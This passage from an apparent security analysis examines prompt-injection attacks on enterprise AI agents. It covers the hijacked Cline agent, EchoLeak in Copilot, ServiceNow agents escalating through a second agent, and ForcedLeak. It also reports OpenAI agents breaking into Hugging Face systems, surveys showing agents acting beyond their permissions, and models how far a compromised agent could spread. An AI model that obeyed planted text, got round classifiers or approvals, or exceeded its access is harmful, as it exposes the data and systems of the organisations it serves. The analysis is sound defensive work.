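The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline regards OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that anyone's data was exposed. The same entry includes a report that Cline's program had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours at an even pace. Whoever published the package could have included something much more harmful, and developers' machines often hold source code and other keys.

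The thief probably got in through the agent, but this is not entirely certain. Khan found signs of cache tampering in the nightly job's failures between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a particular GitHub issue with injected text in its title, which makes this explanation much more likely.

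The agent and the nightly job both ran on GitHub's service and had permission to use the cache, so the attacker didn't need to cross a boundary inside Cline's own network. Khan recommends giving such an agent only the tools it needs, keeping shared caches out of jobs that hold publishing keys, and using separate keys for test versions. If the thief took the token by 3 February, Cline had two weeks in which revoking it would have prevented the bad release.

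### Other real cases

Planted text can come from companies as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been using prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The company described this as one of its anti-abuse measures and said in December 2026 that it would stop. If the agents needed Alibaba Cloud for their work, the prompts presumably arrived over a connection that the agents' owners had to allow.

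Criminals are developing tools for planting instructions in material that agents read, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), so real attacks may become more common. But thieves often have simpler options. Those who stole Salesloft's tokens, for example, did not need to hijack the chat agent that used them.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's mail and documents to answer questions. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could cause Copilot to leak company data, even if the recipient clicked nothing. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, exposed any material Copilot had gathered for its answer. Microsoft completed a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

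There is no known data theft. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not access sensitive user data.

Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a filter for links. The email came in as ordinary mail, Copilot gathered material it had permission to read, and the data would have gone out over the web. Network segmentation inside the company would have had no forbidden connection to block.

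Restricting outgoing traffic might have helped. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes the flaw to a combination he had already seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of theft. An office assistant can hardly do without the first two, so the third is usually the easiest to restrict.

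### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests, and its Now Assist agents can ask one another for help with a task. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, disclosed that attackers could exploit this feature with planted text.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He planted an instruction in one of this user's tickets, and an administrator then had an agent work on that ticket. The agent was meant to read and summarise tickets, but it got help from a second agent that could also edit them. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant a user administrator rights and to email records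 out of the company.

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is slightly misleading when it describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. By default, both agents worked with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, though the second agent had more powerful tools. If an ordinary employee had started the same task, the agents could have reached only what that employee could.

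The attack stayed within one application, so the agents crossed no network boundary. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but didn't prevent it. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It clarified its documentation but left customers to change their own settings.

AppOmni recommends having a person approve sensitive actions and dividing agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one task. Dividing agents this way resembles network segmentation, but it happens inside an application, where a firewall has no effect. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but customers can follow both recommendations without it.

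### How often the attacks spread

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They chose cases they considered prominent and gave no stricter selection rule. Most are demonstrations by researchers. For each case, they recorded which of seven stages the attack included. The stages start with getting planted text to the model and end with the harm itself, and lateral movement is the sixth.

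Their definition of lateral movement is broad. It includes a demonstration in which a calendar invitation caused Google Assistant to open the Zoom video app on the same device. The last column below is a stricter count, which leaves out the four cases where they attribute the movement simply to the agent's permissions:

| Period | Cases | Lateral movement | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
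| 2024 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 (38%) | 5 (24%) |
| Total | 36 | 11 (31%) | 7 (19%) |

Some other totals in the paper are inconsistent. For example, the number of attacks that went through four or more stages is at least 21 in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction. The lateral movement figures do match the paper's case-by-case list.

The rise from 25 to 38 per cent is weak evidence of a trend. If two more of the 12 cases from 2024 had involved lateral movement, that year's share would have been 42 per cent. The number of published attacks also depends on what researchers choose to study as well as what is possible, and they may have started looking for attacks that spread once the first ones attracted attention. Researchers continue to publish new attacks quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams disclosed different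 ones within ten days in July 2026.

In the seven cases under the stricter count, the attack spread through material or services that agents, applications or users shared. In two of them, injected text made an assistant copy the text into outgoing messages, where it could redirect the recipients' assistants. Another attack spread through code repositories. Brodt and colleagues contrast this kind of spread with traditional malware, which exploits network flaws or steals credentials. The agents at OpenAI that left messages for one another on a package server also influenced each other through a service they all had permission to use.

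Only two of the 36 attacks used planted text alone to give the outsider continuing control, by making the agent fetch new instructions from the internet. A few others installed ordinary malware to maintain control. In most cases the planted text already contained what the attack needed, so cutting the outsider's connection to the agent would not have stopped it.

### Would network barriers have helped?

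In the Cline, Copilot and ServiceNow cases, agents used permitted connections, so segmentation would have blocked little. The review suggests that using permitted connections is typical, but the way people collect these cases exaggerates the pattern. Brodt and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks that work through conventional software flaws such as memory errors, which leaves out some of the intrusions that an internal boundary might block. Researchers also tend to test products outside a customer's segmented network, so their tests can't show whether a boundary would have limited the damage.

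Five of the 36 attacks ended with the outsider able to run code on a machine. The demonstrations stopped there, but a real intruder would probably have continued, facing the same barriers as any other intruder. The Cline package could also have let an outsider run code at the companies that installed it. In the 1,000-machine example, strict segments would have confined a malicious version on one developer's laptop to 50 machines. Segmentation could have protected many of Cline's users from whoever stole its publishing token, though not the token itself.

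Limits on outgoing connections have a mixed record. Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs agents on customer records, had a list of domains to which data could be sent. In an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers paid five dollars for a listed domain that had expired. The list would have blocked a stranger's own domain, but it had to be kept up to date. None of the published cases clearly shows such a list stopping a theft, but failed attacks are seldom published.

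Human approval is the clearest example of a control that can stop a redirected agent. AppOmni says its attacks worked only where agents could use their tools without supervision. If the administrator had needed to approve copying a restricted ticket into a stranger's ticket, they could have seen the odd request before it did any harm.

Requiring human approval does not always stop these attacks. In January 2026, researchers showed that Notion's AI assistant saved its edits before the user had approved them, which allowed human resources data to leak. In another demonstration, planted text led GitHub's coding assistant to add a backdoor that could get past human code review. People who approve dozens of routine actions a day may also stop reading them carefully.

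Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and told Khan that this had helped to reduce its exposure. But a thief with the npm token could bypass this step, because it applied only to Cline's own release process. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases before 9 February, possibly because the thief had not yet tried. The editor extensions probably escaped because Cline had successfully revoked their keys. Cline has since enabled its release job to prove its identity when it publishes to npm, which reduces the need for a long-lived token that someone could steal.

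### How often injection succeeds

All of this depends on an agent obeying the planted text in the first place. The best current models usually don't, but the measured success rates vary enormously:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% |
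| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests | 0% of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FrontierBreach | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | FrontierBreach | 91.4% |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on the competition, which had by far the most attempts. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Every model failed some of the time. But the models are now old, and many attempts probably came from people who were still working out what to try.

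PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* has the most relevant figures for companies and includes models from late 2026. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and plants attacks based on real ones. An attack succeeds if it achieves something harmful, such as stealing data or deploying ransomware. Across the original 21 models, 34.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. The leading models are much less vulnerable than this average, but the differences between them are uncertain because each had only a few hundred trials. The 95 per cent margin of error is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, so those two could easily be equally vulnerable.

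The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was about nine times as high in FrontierBreach as in OpenAI's own tests, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises how often leading models fail its benchmark, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from low failure rates. The tests also differ in substance. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Claude Opus 5's failure rate of zero applies to browser agents in Anthropic's own software. Even for those agents, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent if the 129 scenarios are independent trials.

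A single model's results can vary just as much between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent.

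Extrapolating from the success rate of a single attempt can overstate the risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would pass 78.6 per cent after only eight tries. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200, which suggests that some attacks almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them. If attempts were independent, an agent with GPT-6 Astra's 7.6 per cent rate would have a 91 per cent chance of being redirected at least once by 30 planted emails. The real chance is probably lower, but well above 7.6 per cent.

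A determined attacker can also practise before sending anything. The competition's participants found strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attack that works on one system has a fair chance of working on another. Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest failure rate in the competition, at 0.5 per cent, but Khan's attack worked every time he tried it on a copy of Cline's set-up. The average rates probably greatly understate the risk for a company whose agent an outsider can copy and study.

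## An estimate for three kinds of enterprise agent

This section gives a rough estimate of how much network isolation and other defences would limit three kinds of compromised agent: a mail and document assistant with one employee's rights, a coding agent that can build and publish software, and an operations agent that manages a company's cloud systems. The estimate assumes each agent is already compromised, so it leaves out the chance that a planted email fails or that the agent refuses to go on. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the results are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting losses.

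### What access agents have

An agent's reach depends heavily on whose identity it uses. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Respondents could choose several answers, and 43 per cent said agents in their organisation used shared service accounts, 31 per cent said agents worked under a human user's identity, and only 36 per cent said agents had dedicated identities. Three quarters agreed that agents often get more access than they need, though most of those agreed only "somewhat". Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

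Managers seem to overestimate how tightly they restrict agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders commissioned by the security company Cequence. Of those surveyed, 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33 per cent had applied least privilege. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, 65 per cent reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8 per cent said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions.

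Usage records are better evidence than opinions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that, over 90 days, 2.4 million workers opened 9 per cent of the sensitive records they could access. It also found that 31 per cent of workers could change or delete sensitive data, so an assistant with an employee's access rights could often do more than read it.

Oso's headline figure, that workers used only 4 per cent of their permissions, is harder to interpret. Oso also reports that 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and that those who did used 17 per cent of their permissions. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.7 per cent, which is consistent with the headline figure only if active workers hold far more permissions than everyone else. The 9 per cent figure is therefore a better input, although 90 days is too short to include records that somebody needs once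 a year. Oso and its research partner, Cyera, both sell access controls. Cyera's account of the study, *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), adds that some companies had made nearly 30 per cent of users administrators.

Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that 0.01 per cent of machine identities in one dataset controlled 80 per cent of the cloud resources. An operations agent could easily be one of those identities, though it might not need all that access. NHIMG's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* cites a finding that 92 per cent of identities with sensitive cloud permissions did not use them in 90 days.

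Many of these credentials also last a long time. In Baron's survey, 20 per cent of organisations replaced agents' credentials continuously or after each use, 9 per cent rarely or never did, and 33 per cent of respondents didn't know. Sophos' *State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) found that only 34 per cent of organisations regularly audit or replace the credentials of service accounts and other software identities.

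### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice rules out the coding and operations agents, and probably most mail assistants. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job is complete and humans to approve high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

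NIST, the US standards institute, likewise says that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. In October 2026, it and two other US agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that depart from their instructions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI, and the document mainly addresses organisations that train or test very capable agents. It recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for that traffic, and a way to stop agents quickly. It also tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations.

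None of this guidance estimates how much it helps to narrow an agent's credentials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this for an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, giving riskier permissions more weight. Compared with granting every permission, limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9 per cent. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions each task needed increased the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

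But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of the test tasks, above the 10 per cent limit Noyan had set for practical use. The measure counts these mistakes as reductions in risk. An outsider who can alter the task description can also trick the model into granting too many permissions.

A company could limit the damage from a hijacked agent by separating reading from writing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gathers evidence and proposes a change under one identity, while a second identity with narrower rights carries it out. The company has to enforce this separation itself because, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often pick a tool with more privilege than the job requires.

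### Reach in three set-ups

The estimate uses the same invented company as before, with 1,000 machines in 20 segments and one administrator password that works on every machine. The company now also has 400 cloud systems and 100 online data stores, such as mailboxes and shared folders. Each of these counts as one system.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, cloud systems and data stores | 1,000, 400 and 100 | Illustrative |
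| Data stores one employee can open | 40 | Illustrative |
| Share of reachable data that the employee needs | 9% | Measured for human workers by Oso |
| Systems the build credentials can change | 100 machines in two other segments, 100 cloud systems | Illustrative |
| Share of the cloud that the operations agent controls | 80% | Measured for a group of identities, as reported by Help Net Security |
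| Credential access removed by limits for each task | 84.4% | Measured at an invented company by Noyan |

The mail assistant has no shell, so it can only use its mail and document tools. It can reach the employee's 40 data stores whether or not the company divides its internal network. Limiting it to 9 per cent of these would leave about four.

The coding agent does have a shell. On an open network, it can get into all 1,000 machines with the shared password and change 100 cloud systems with its build credentials. On a strictly segmented network, it can reach the 50 machines in its own segment and the 200 systems that its build credentials can change. If its credentials cover only the current task, the number of systems they can change falls from 200 to about 31.

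The operations agent also has a shell and its own segment of 50 machines. Its cloud rights cover 320 systems, or about 50 if its credentials are narrow.

| Agent | Open network | Segmented | Segmented, narrow credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Coding agent | 1,100 | 250 | 81 |
| Operations agent | 1,320 | 370 | 100 |

Segmentation reduces the coding agent's reach by 77 per cent and the operations agent's by 72 per cent. Narrower credentials then remove about 70 per cent of each agent's remaining reach.

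These results depend on what the credentials allow. If the operations agent's cloud rights let it change the rules between segments, it can reopen the connections between them and reach 1,320 systems again, much as OpenAI's agents opened new connections to the internet on 19 July.

The table also leaves out movement through content. If the coding agent obeyed a planted instruction in a document from the mail assistant, the outsider would reach 290 systems on the segmented network instead of 40.

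### Adding time

An agent may not have time to reach everything. The number of systems it gets into before someone stops it is roughly

N = min(R, T / t)

where R is its reach, T is the time until containment and t is the time it takes per new system. An agent that needs five minutes per system, for example, gets into 12 in an hour, as long as at least 12 are within reach.

The time per system is the most uncertain input. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production workers in the 46 hours between their first command there and their last recorded action, or about one worker every 67 minutes. They took individual actions much more often, but The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) notes that most of these failed. The agents weren't trying to take over as many machines as possible.

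CrowdStrike's average human breakout time is 29 minutes, and the agents in Unit 42's ransomware case worked up to 34 times as fast as people would. Dividing 29 minutes by 34 gives 51 seconds for the fast end. The estimate uses five minutes for the coding and operations agents, a guess between these extremes, and one minute for the mail assistant, which only has to open another mailbox or folder.

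The containment times are one hour, 13 hours (about how long OpenAI's agents took to gain high-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters) and 14 days (Mandiant's median dwell time).

| Agent | Contained after | Open network | Segmented | Segmented, narrow credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | 1 hour | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Mail assistant | 13 hours | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Mail assistant | 14 days | 40 | 40 | 4 |
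| Coding agent | 1 hour | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coding agent | 13 hours | 156 | 156 | 81 |
| Coding agent | 14 days | 1,100 | 250 | 81 |
| Operations agent | 1 hour | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Operations agent | 13 hours | 156 | 156 | 100 |
| Operations agent | 14 days | 1,320 | 370 | 100 |

The mail assistant opens everything within 40 minutes, so even containing it after an hour is too late. The coding agent needs almost four days to get through the open network, but only 21 hours to get through the segmented one. A company with a segmented network therefore saves no systems by cutting its detection time from 14 days to two. To save any, it has to stop the agent within 21 hours, or within about seven if the agent's credentials are narrow.

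Segmentation does not change the count at one hour or 13 hours, because the agent runs out of time before it runs out of systems. But the estimate understates the value of segmentation. The formula treats all systems alike, although on an open network the agent could spend its first hour on payroll and the backups. Boundaries may also slow the agent down. With the 450 per cent delay from Bishop Fox's test, the coding agent would reach 28 systems in 13 hours instead of 156, though boundaries would not slow it on routes it uses every day.

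The figures for narrow credentials are too low if the compromise outlasts a single task. Suppose the coding agent gets one task a day, each with access to a random 31 of the 200 systems, and the planted instruction stays in its memory. After 14 days it will have had access to about 181 of them, bringing its total reach to 231, nearly the same as with broad credentials. Starting each task with a new agent and an empty memory would prevent this. The three US agencies similarly recommend single-use infrastructure where possible.

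### Which input matters most

Containment time changes the answer most. For the coding agent on an open network, going from one hour to 14 days raises the estimate from 12 systems to 1,100. The importance of the other inputs depends on when the company stops the agent. The ranges below are for the coding agent on a segmented network with broad credentials, changing one input at a time:

| Input | Values tried | Systems reached in 13 hours | Systems reached in 14 days |
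|---|---|---|---|
| Time per system | 1 hour or 1 minute | 13 or 250 | 250 either way |
| Network | Segmented or open | 156 either way | 250 or 1,100 |
| Credentials | Narrow or broad | 81 or 156 | 81 or 250 |

If a company stops an agent within a day, the agent's speed matters more than the network's layout. Over two weeks, speed hardly matters, because even an agent that needs an hour per system can take over everything in the segmented network. The remaining uncertainty is how much of the network the agent can reach. A company can measure that on its own network, though it can't easily measure how fast a future agent will work.

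### Do data on human intruders carry over?

Much of the evidence on lateral movement comes from human intruders. Agents differ from them in ways that push the estimate in both directions:

| How an agent differs | Input affected | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts faster | Time per system | Raises it |
| Works in parallel | Time per system | Raises it |
| Starts with valid credentials | Reach and containment time | Raises it |
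| Leaves detailed logs | Containment time | Lowers it |
| May lack general-purpose tools | Reach | Lowers it |
| Has a central off switch | Containment time | Lowers it |

Working in parallel could make an attack much faster. If ten copies of the coding agent divided the work perfectly, they would get through one system every 30 seconds and the whole segmented network in about two hours. Real agents would take longer, since the ones at Hugging Face duplicated each other's work and interfered with each other.

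A lack of tools can limit an agent's reach even more. If the mail assistant had a shell on the open network, it could use the shared password to get into 1,000 more machines, raising its reach from 40 systems to 1,040. Human intrusion data would therefore greatly overstate the danger from an agent without a shell, though this does not apply to the coding agent.

Detailed logs help only if somebody can interpret them in time. Baron found that 68 per cent of organisations could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and 16 per cent in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents. For now, logs probably help investigators after an attack more than they help defenders catch a hijacked agent in the first hour.

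Organisations also cannot always rely on being able to shut an agent off. In Baron's survey, 49 per cent of organisations could disable an agent's identity, but 7 per cent had no clear way of revoking its access, and only 29 per cent of respondents were very confident they could do so quickly. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* likewise reports that companies still lack ways to monitor agents' behaviour, revoke their credentials and shut them down.

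Switching off an agent also doesn't cancel keys it has already passed to an outsider. Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if nobody notices the theft. If Hugging Face's VPN key had lasted only a day, for example, it would have expired before OpenAI's agents used it.

Data on how far human attackers get apply fairly well to an agent with a shell, because a server that accepts a stolen password will accept it from a person or a program. The timing data apply poorly. Fourteen days is a reasonable test of a slow response, but it doesn't predict how long a hijacked agent would go unnoticed.

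### Ranking the defences

The next table adds one defence at a time and assumes the agent otherwise has 14 days. For approval, it assumes a person must agree to each change the coding agent makes with its build credentials. The reviewer is inattentive and refuses only one suspicious request in ten, but the company stops the agent after the first refusal, so on average nine requests get through. The agent is also assumed to have first taken over every machine it can reach by password.

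| Defence added | Mail assistant | Coding agent, open network | Coding agent, segmented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,100 | 250 |
| Containment within one hour | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Segmentation | 40 | 250 | Already in place |
| Approval for risky actions | 40 | 1,009 | 59 |
| Narrower credentials | 4 | 1,016 | 81 |
| Outbound limits | 40 | 1,100 | 250 |

The controls rank in the same order for the operations agent as for the coding agent, with faster detection first, followed by segmentation, approval, narrower credentials and outbound limits. For the mail assistant, only narrower credentials reduce the count.

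Detection comes out ahead, but that result depends on the company noticing the agent and stopping it within an hour. Hugging Face probably took between 43 and 58 hours to detect its intruders. At five minutes per system, a delay that long would let the coding agent into 516 to 696 systems on an open network, more than the 250 it could reach with segmentation. Even with a response after 13 hours, the agent would reach more systems than it would with segmentation if it needed less than about three minutes for each. Segmentation also works when nobody is watching, so it is the safer first choice for a company with an open network.

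Narrower credentials and approval do little to limit the coding agent on an open network because the shared password gives it another way into every machine. They help much more after segmentation, when the agent's own credentials provide most of its remaining reach. The estimate favours approval, since a reviewer who approves every request would leave the count at 250.

A company can also limit an agent's total use of its credentials. *Bounded Agents* describes a system that assigns each resource points based on the harm it could cause, and deducts those points from the agent's budget before each action. An agent can't give another agent more access or budget than it has itself. If the coding agent could change only 20 systems before a person renewed its budget, it would reach at most 70 on the segmented network, including the 50 in its own segment. This limit would hold even if nobody noticed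 the compromise.

Outbound limits rank last only because the table counts systems reached, not data stolen. A hijacked mail assistant that can't send anything out might read all 40 stores without giving the outsider any documents. But a mail assistant has to send mail, so the company would also need to require approval for messages to new recipients. If a misaligned agent isn't trying to steal data, an outbound limit mainly protects other organisations.

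The count also leaves out the coding agent's publishing credentials, which could do more harm than all its movement inside the company. Cline's command-line program had around 90,000 downloads a week when someone published an unauthorised version. At that rate, a malicious release would get about 540 downloads in one hour, 7,000 in 13 hours and 180,000 in 14 days. Segmenting the publisher's network would not reduce these numbers, and neither would an outbound limit, because it would have to allow connections to the public registry. Requiring a person to approve each release could prevent the harm if a stolen token can't bypass the approval the way one did at Cline.
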